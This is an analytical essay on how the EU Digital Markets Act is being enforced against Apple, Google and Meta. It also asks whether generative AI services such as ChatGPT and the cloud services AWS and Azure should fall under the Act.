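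On 18 August 2026 Apple (2026) announced another set of terms, which it said would "resolve Apple's disagreements with the Commission". Under these terms, due to take effect on 1 October, Apple charges a commission of 15 percent when a customer follows a link out of an App Store app and buys elsewhere, or 10 percent if the developer belongs to one of its reduced-rate programmes. For apps from other stores or the web, the commission is 5 percent on digital sales. A Commission spokesperson welcomed the changes and promised to monitor them, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026).

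Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* is much more critical. By its figures, the two fees that Apple abolished for links came to between 7 and 15 percent of a sale, so the new commission looks a lot like the old fees. It also objects that nobody outside the talks can find out why the Commission accepted this, because there is no decision to read or challenge. Meta's case ended in a similar way. In December 2025 the Commission acknowledged Meta's plan to offer a version of Facebook and Instagram with less personalised advertising. In its decision against Meta, the Commission had doubted that users can consent freely to a company so much more powerful than they are, and it did not explain whether it still had that doubt.

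The Commission could say in its defence that negotiation brought results. Apple had charged 50 cents for each first annual installation beyond a million, which could ruin a free app with many users and few sales. A five percent commission on sales takes little from such an app. Xinhua quotes the head of Aptoide, a rival app store, calling the new terms one of the most significant changes to Apple's distribution model since the Act came into force. Daily penalties would probably have led to another lawsuit. But the terms for rival app stores are also the subject of a separate investigation, which the Commission opened in June 2024. If the Commission closes that investigation without a finding because Apple has changed its terms, it will do what van den Boom and Podszun say the law forbids.

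The Commission took 28 months to reach its Google decision. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reported that the Commission fined the company on 23 July 2026 for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting app developers. Google had 60 days to comply. On the same day, The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reported that further fines were unlikely because regulators saw good progress. Since the two Alphabet cases were separate proceedings, Alphabet probably has two of the three decisions that would support a presumption of systematic non-compliance.

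The Commission fines and negotiates, often with the same company at the same time. For *The Anatomy of the DMA Process*, Feasey, Monti and de Streel (2026) interviewed 21 people from gatekeepers, business users and other interested parties, and they describe a series of continuing dialogues in which the participants work out what compliance means. The practice of "regulatory dialogue" seems to have survived even though the lawmakers deleted the phrase.

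### Showing that a measure works

Under Article 8(1), a gatekeeper must "ensure and demonstrate compliance", and its measures must be "effective in achieving the objectives" of the Act and of the particular duty. Podszun thinks this is probably the most intriguing part of the law. The company has to show that its solution works, unlike in an Article 102 case. Torsten Körber, a German competition lawyer, complained that the draft reversed the "burden of intervention" as well as the burden of proof.

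Podszun blames economists' influence on competition law for much of the delay, but he sees a role for them in enforcing the Act. He reports that he, the economist Amelia Fletcher and others, working on a joint paper, found good uses for economics under the Act "without corrupting its speedy application". Economists would develop indicators and benchmarks for whether a gatekeeper's measures have any effect, rather than ask whether self-preferencing harms consumers, which the Act has settled. He saw no sign in the first compliance reports of how the companies themselves defined "effective".

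Such indicators are hard to interpret. If few people choose a new browser on a choice screen, the screen may be badly designed, or people may like the browser they have. Testing different screens on random groups of users would help to distinguish these explanations, but only the gatekeeper can easily run that test.

The Commission will also need time to weigh competing evidence about whether a measure is effective, as Google's reaction to its fine shows. According to Rao (2026), in *Google is facing a $1 billion fine*, Google told Android Authority that it had removed some travel results to comply and that bookings then fell significantly. The Act excludes an efficiency defence, but Google can present the same numbers as evidence about effectiveness, because hotels are business users and fairness to business users is one of the Act's two objectives. Comparison sites will bring other numbers,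 which the Commission will also have to consider.

### Advice for the Commission

The most practical proposals come from *Enforcing the Digital Markets Act* (Crémer, Dinielli and colleagues, 2023), written by nine lawyers and economists, including Podszun. The nine say they all consider each recommendation well-founded but give the recommendations different weight, so none is simply Podszun's own.

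Crémer and colleagues start with the annual compliance report. They say it should contain technical and economic facts that others can verify, the changes the company has made, and the analysis that led it to believe those changes are enough. After the first year, it should add figures on how many businesses enter, how often users switch, and how prices and terms develop. They note that an informative report makes a company easier to investigate, so a short-staffed Commission might investigate the honest companies first, which would give companies a reason to write vague reports. They therefore want the Commission to treat a vague report as a sign of a possible breach and investigate the company that wrote it.

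Inside the Commission, they would give a leading role to officials who specialise in one gatekeeper. An official who has followed Apple for years will know how its fees and software fit together, but will also spend years talking to Apple's lawyers. Van den Boom and Podszun later warned that constant informal contact can lead officials to adopt a company's view. They propose taking minutes of every meeting and passing them on to others or publishing them. The two proposals work well together, but keeping minutes matters more if the Commission gives specialists a leading role.

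The group also thought that opening up Google's advertising business might require Google to sell parts of it. The Commission can order a sale under the Act only after repeated breaches, so the group advised it to distinguish carefully between Google's practices in order to open several investigations. This is sensible if the practices really are different, but if the Commission splits one course of conduct into three cases to show repeated breaches, a court may well count them as one.

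Finally, the group wanted someone independent to evaluate the Act, and wanted the Commission or Parliament to start organising this at once.

### Lawsuits in national courts

Only the Commission can penalise a breach. National authorities can investigate but must leave the decision to the Commission. In 2022 Podszun suspected that the Commission had overestimated its strength when it claimed this role. He and van den Boom call the Commission's exclusive role the Act's "Achilles' heel", because nobody can realistically force the Commission to act. Competitors have no formal right to complain, and a court is unlikely to order an investigation.

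Podszun argues for private enforcement of the Act. In 2021 he criticised the Commission's draft for containing no rules on it. Article 39 of the final Act lets national courts ask the Commission for information or an opinion and forbids them to contradict its decisions, but it does not specify a successful claimant's remedies. In his Bundestag statement, Podszun asked Germany to give claimants the remedies of competition law, including damages, and to send their cases to the specialised competition courts. The legislature did both in November 2023 and gave the Bundeskartellamt the power to investigate breaches.

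Early judgments have gone both for and against gatekeepers. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI models on public posts. It took the preliminary view that putting posts into a training dataset does not "combine" data in the sense of Article 5(2). In August 2025 the Regional Court in Mainz ruled for 1&1, which runs the email services GMX and Web.de. It found that Google had broken the Act by steering people towards a Gmail address when they set up an Android phone.

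The Mainz judgment is the kind of enforcement Podszun had in mind, because a competitor enforced a fairly clear rule without waiting for the Commission. The Cologne case shows the risk of this approach. In urgent proceedings, judges had to interpret a central term of the Act without a Commission decision or time to ask the Court of Justice, and courts elsewhere may interpret it differently.

Suing is also easier for some companies than for others. 1&1 is large and has its own customers, while a small app developer may lose its business if it annoys Apple. Van den Boom and Podszun accept that dependent companies tend to avoid such fights. A Commission decision that already establishes the breach would help these companies most. In November 2025 a Berlin court awarded the price-comparison site Idealo about €465 million against Google. The claim was under Article 102 rather than the Act, but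 Idealo did not have to prove the abuse itself because it could rely on the Commission's 2017 Google Shopping decision.

### Speed and the rights of defence

Gatekeepers and their supporters think the procedure is already too harsh. ICLE, an American research centre critical of much platform regulation, objects that the Commission can punish companies without the safeguards of traditional antitrust proceedings. Under the Act, a gatekeeper can see the file and reply to the preliminary findings, but it may get as little as 14 days to reply and has no right to an oral hearing.

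Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, a competition lawyer at the London School of Economics, made a deeper objection when the Act was still a draft. In competition law, the need to prove effects limits what an authority can do, and judges can check whether it has proved them. If the law drops that requirement, he argued, the Commission gains discretion and the courts have less to review.

Podszun answers that lawmakers wanted this after years of slow cases, and that the companies concerned can look after themselves. Van den Boom and Podszun doubt that an ordinary procedure can overburden a company that the law regulates because of its economic power. They also infer from the 12-month target that a gatekeeper must confine its defence to the main points and not drag out the case.

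That inference is weak. The target is meant to make the Commission work faster, and van den Boom and Podszun themselves say that it is not a strict deadline. It is hard to see how such a target could limit what a company facing a fine of up to 10 percent of its turnover may say. It is also not clear that long defences caused the delays so far. The Commission spent 28 months on Google even though it did not have to define a market or prove dominance.

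They are more convincing when they insist on formal decisions. They admit that a gatekeeper "can never be sure that it is or remains compliant", because the Commission can reopen a case if a measure turns out not to work. An informal understanding adds to this uncertainty, as the company cannot rely on it and its competitors cannot read it. From a reasoned decision, the company at least learns what it did wrong, and the judges whom Ibáñez Colomo worries about can review it.

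## Whether generative AI and cloud services should fall under the Act

The Act entered into force in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, as Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* notes. Its list of ten core platform services has no entry for generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request). The list does include cloud computing (renting out computing power and storage over the internet), but no company is a gatekeeper for it yet. The dispute over AI is mostly about whether the Act covers it at all, while the dispute over cloud is about whether the big providers qualify as gatekeepers and whether the Act's duties would do much good there.

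### What Podszun has said

Podszun's March 2024 blog column has a short passage headed "No AI in the DMA?" He had Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, generate the main paragraph, which he judged "a bit dull, but well summarised". According to that paragraph, the Act does not explicitly focus on AI but could apply to it indirectly, and might not adequately cover generative systems that become gateways to other services.

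Podszun was joking more than taking a position. He added that he hoped the paragraph did not infringe the copyright of Ayse Gizem Yasar and her co-authors, and one of its sentences does match the abstract of their paper almost word for word. In *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act*, Yasar, Chong and colleagues (2023) argue that certain AI software should become a core platform service and certain developers should become gatekeepers. Podszun praised a summary of their concern but did not say whether he shared their conclusion.

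Podszun was more serious later in the same column, when he described a panel on AI at the Bundeskartellamt's conference in Berlin. He took from it that the "AI Tech Stack", the layers of technology that an AI product needs, is "highly concentrated in the hands of BigTech with disastrous potential for foreclosure", meaning the shutting out of rivals. He also hinted that competition authorities struggle to review AI deals, citing the Bundeskartellamt's 2023 finding that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under merger control. It is unclear from these remarks whether he thought the Act was the right remedy.

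In late 2025 Podszun and six other researchers from the SCiDA project replied to a consultation on draft guidelines about how the Act fits together with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The University of Exeter's announcement, *Digital markets and data protection guidelines “silence” on AI training*, reports that they objected because the draft did not deal with AI training. They wanted it to state that a gatekeeper needs consent before it trains a foundation model (the large general model behind products such as chatbots) on data combined from several core platform services. This is hard to reconcile with the Cologne court's preliminary view in the Meta case that putting posts into a training dataset does not "combine" data. In the announcement, Podszun himself makes a narrower point, repeating a warning from the British competition authority that AI could strengthen a company in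 a field that yields rich data, which would then help it build better models.

In April 2026, an expert panel on competition and AI at the German economics ministry, with Podszun as one of its three chairs, took a far more definite position. Its final report, *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (Podszun, Bendes and colleagues, 2026), recommends classifying AI applications as core platform services, naming cloud gatekeepers on qualitative criteria, and developing the Act's obligations further for both. The panel otherwise wanted less regulation, including a simpler GDPR and AI Act, but it made an exception for the Digital Markets Act because it regards the Act as making competition possible.

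The panel adopted its recommendations collectively, with a note that they do not necessarily express each member's opinion. Podszun was also responsible for the scientific commentary printed with them, so he was close to the text, but as a chair he may have signed a compromise that he would have worded differently. Some panel members also had a commercial interest in the subject. Another chair helps run Schwarz Digits and another member heads T-Systems, both of which compete with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud services.

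The wording on AI is also very broad. It covers even spell checkers, which nobody considers gateways. The word "classify" leaves unclear whether the panel wanted a new category or a broad interpretation of the existing ones, and the choice makes a difference of several years.

### How the Act can reach AI

Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI in Check* describes three possibilities. The simplest is that a gatekeeper builds AI into a service the Commission has already designated. Google's AI summaries, for example, appear in Google Search, so Google has to obey the Act's rules for search engines when it shows them.

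Some duties also affect a gatekeeper's separate AI products. The dispute over Siri AI concerns Apple's duty to open its operating system to rival assistants. In January 2026 the Commission opened two specification proceedings on similar questions for Google. One concerned how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that its assistant Gemini uses. The other concerned Google's duty to share search data with rival search engines, including whether chatbot providers can claim this data.

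This protection requires no new law, but it binds only companies that are already gatekeepers. *Integration of Generative AI in the Digital Markets Act* therefore argues that the protection can have only limited effect, and favours a separate category for generative AI.

A second possibility is that an AI product fits one of the ten existing categories by itself. The Commission can then designate its provider in the usual way.

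The third option is to add a category, which only the EU legislature can do. Under Article 19, the Commission first carries out a market investigation into whether a service belongs on the list, and has 18 months to report. It can then propose an amendment, which the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, must adopt. The original Act took 21 months from proposal to adoption. At that pace, a new category would take about four years to bind any company, including time for the investigation, designation and compliance.

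The Commission has not begun that process for AI. WilmerHale's *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2025) attributes the Commission's hesitation to uncertainty about how to define the category and who would qualify, since companies often embed AI in broader services. In its first review of the Act, published on 28 April 2026, the Commission concluded that the law did not currently need revision. According to Slaughter and May's *Cloud and AI in focus for DMA*, it also signalled that it would turn to cloud and AI next.

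### ChatGPT as an example

The most likely existing category for ChatGPT is the search engine. The Act defines this as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and that returns results in any format. ChatGPT does this when it looks something up on the web, but not when it drafts a letter from what the model learned in training. It might also be a virtual assistant, which the Act defines as software that processes questions or tasks and, in response, provides access to other services or controls devices. ChatGPT would fit this definition when it books a hotel through another company's app.

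In 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with illegal content and other risks of online services. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to be designated in this way, and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The two laws define a search engine in nearly the same words, so the Commission could hardly argue that ChatGPT is not one under the Digital Markets Act. Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* concludes that designation as a gatekeeper "no longer looks far-fetched", provided that OpenAI meets the criteria.

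OpenAI easily meets some of the Act's thresholds. Investors valued it at $500 billion in October 2025, well above the €75 billion threshold. PinMeTo's *EU weighs ChatGPT as a Digital Markets Act gatekeeper*, a post on a marketing software company's blog, notes that ChatGPT's announced user numbers exceed the Act's threshold and that the Commission has called a designation possible. The Act also requires 10,000 business users, which a search engine can easily reach because the businesses whose websites it indexes count.

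The harder condition to meet is time, because user numbers have to reach the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU in each of three financial years. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search function only at the end of October 2024. By OpenAI's count, the function had about 41 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million in the following six months. If only the search function counts, the presumption cannot apply before 2028.

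The Commission could act sooner through the qualitative route in Article 3(8). It would only have to show that OpenAI's position will foreseeably become entrenched, even if it is not yet entrenched, and in that case it could impose just a selection of the duties. This option suits a market that may tip quickly, but it requires predicting which company will win, and authorities are not especially good at that.

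If OpenAI became a gatekeeper for search, the Act would bar it from ranking its own services above those of rivals. A chatbot often gives one answer instead of a list, but the Act's definition of ranking applies even if a service shows only one result. Proving a breach would be much harder, because the model composes each answer afresh and two people with the same question may get different recommendations. An investigator would need many test queries to find a pattern.

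OpenAI would also have to share search data with competitors. But a company that runs a search engine can demand such data from Google. OpenAI therefore has a reason to call ChatGPT a search engine when it wants Google's data, but to deny that it is one when the Commission counts its users.

ChatGPT does more than search, and its other functions may come to matter more. Goehsl (2026) argues in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI* that AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, fall under none of the Act's categories. That seems too strong for an agent that shops or books travel, because the Act's definition of a virtual assistant mentions tasks and access to other services. The argument is more convincing for an agent that writes software inside a company's own systems and never connects the company with another business.

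Goehsl would close the gap either with a general definition of core platform services or by letting the Commission add services to the list by delegated act, which it adopts itself under powers the legislature has given it. Goehsl takes the rules for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act as a model. Using delegated acts would be much faster than amending the DMA. It would also let the Commission decide which industries the law covers, as well as which companies, and those industries would have good reason to object.

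### Cloud providers and the user thresholds

The Act clearly covers cloud computing as a category, but its user-number thresholds are hard to apply to cloud providers. An app store connects businesses with consumers, and its operator can count both. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells computing capacity to businesses. When a business uses that capacity to run an online shop, the shop's customers usually have no dealings with AWS. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* calls this a "platform-pipeline mismatch".

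BEREC (2025), the body in which the EU's telecoms regulators cooperate, pointed to lock-in and the small number of large providers, and called designation "now necessary". Two months later, on 18 November 2025, the Commission opened three market investigations. Two were about whether AWS and Microsoft Azure should be designated, and the third was about whether the Act's duties can deal with unfair practices in the cloud. The Commission did not open one on Google Cloud, although Reuters' *EU probes Amazon, Microsoft's cloud services for potential curbs* (2025) lists it as the world's third-largest provider.

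In its preliminary findings of June 2026 on AWS and Azure, the European Commission relied on evidence other than user numbers. It pointed to the two services' turnover, to investments that seem to have outpaced those of competitors, and to customers who would find it expensive to leave. It also found that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when customers choose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure seem to keep much of the extra demand within their own ecosystems.

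All of this shows that businesses depend on AWS and Azure. It is weaker evidence that they are gateways through which businesses reach their customers, as Article 3(1) requires. If an online shop moved from AWS to another provider overnight, its customers would probably not notice. Amazon and Microsoft may well make this argument in court. The Commission's best reply is that the legislature put cloud computing on the list and must have thought a cloud service could be a gateway in some sense, because otherwise the entry would be pointless.

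Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted a decision to designate both services in November, though the date could slip. The Act's target of about a year passed on 18 November, and the decisions were still outstanding in early December. The German panel had asked the government to press for open proceedings to end within the statutory year. Even if the decisions come soon, the companies will have six months to comply, so little will change for customers before the middle of 2027.

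### What the duties would change

AWS objects that the EU already regulates cloud services through the Data Act and that more rules could deter investment. It has a point about switching, because the Data Act already requires cloud providers of every size to let customers move, and from 12 January 2027 it forbids them to charge for the switch. A gatekeeper's duty to let customers take their data elsewhere would therefore add less for cloud services than it did for social networks.

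The Digital Markets Act adds more where a provider competes with its own customers. Amazon, for example, hosts other companies' software and also sells rival software. Article 6(2) would forbid Amazon from using its customers' non-public data to compete with them. BEREC expects this ban to help in neighbouring markets such as AI too.

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung goes further and derives a principle of "cloud neutrality" from Article 6(6), which forbids gatekeepers from restricting switching between services that users reach through a core platform service. It would also apply the ban on tying in Article 5(7) to the systems that control what each employee or program can access in a company's cloud. The second proposal stretches Article 5(7), which covers gatekeepers that require businesses to use the gatekeeper's login, browser engine or payment service in the businesses' own products. A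 court might not accept that a company's internal access controls are comparable.

Some complaints about cloud providers do not fit any of the Act's duties well. Competitors have long objected that Microsoft charges customers more for its business software if they run it on a rival's cloud. The duty in Article 6(12) to offer fair conditions does not cover cloud services.

After an Article 19 investigation, the Commission can update the duties in Articles 5 and 6 by delegated act under Article 12, without a new law. It could, for example, extend a duty from some core platform services to others on the Act's list. It cannot use Article 12 to add a service to the list, so this would help with cloud, which is already listed, but not with a new AI category. The third cloud investigation, which should end by May 2027, could lead to such an update.

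In his 2023 article, Podszun pointed out that Article 12 shifts power from the legislature to the executive. Extending Article 6(12) to the cloud would be a good example. The Commission would gain a say over contract terms in an industry that it says over half of EU businesses rely on. Parliament and the Council could block the delegated act but not amend it. But waiting for the legislature would bring back the delay that Podszun criticises in competition law. Anyone who wants the Act to keep up with cloud and AI will probably have to accept some of this shift.

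### For and against including AI

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, called the April 2026 review a missed opportunity on cloud and AI. It welcomed the plans for cloud designations but thinks the Act's current design severely limits what the Commission can do. In its earlier submission to the review, the institute argued that an oligopoly has emerged in cloud and that a few large companies control the scarce inputs for AI. Podszun raised much the same worry in his 2024 remark about the AI stack.

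If computing power is the bottleneck, that is a stronger reason to regulate cloud services than to regulate chatbots. A developer that rents its capacity from Microsoft or Amazon does not control the bottleneck, so imposing duties on that developer would not make capacity easier to get.

ICLE rejects blanket designations for AI. It sees competition and new entry at every level of the industry, and points out that start-ups, not incumbents, took the early lead in generative AI. It would leave AI to competition law, under which an authority asks in each case what the product is, who its consumers are, and whether people or other technologies could replace it.

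The point about start-ups is a good one. OpenAI had no search engine, phone or social network when it released ChatGPT, which suggests that the feedback loop between data and models is not as decisive as the British authority feared. But an early lead is weak evidence of what will happen once Google and Apple build assistants into the phones people already own. ICLE itself grants in a later paper on AI agents, *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, that concerns about entrenched platforms and self-preferencing remain important. Leaving the matter to competition law also risks another case as slow as Google Shopping.

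Podszun supported inclusion, at least as chair of the German panel that recommended it. His general arguments, which he did not make about AI, appear to support that position only partly. He thinks the Act's main use is to keep gatekeepers from spreading into further services. If so, the most urgent cases are Gemini on Android, Meta's use of its users' posts, and the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, and the Act's existing categories already cover most of this.

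OpenAI is a different case because ChatGPT is the most serious challenge to Google Search in two decades, and so may be the disruptive technology Podszun hopes for. Designating OpenAI early would put new duties on that challenger. Podszun also prefers fixed rules, which require lawmakers to know which practices to forbid. Lawmakers could draw on years of competition cases when they wrote the present duties, but authorities have decided very few cases about chatbots.
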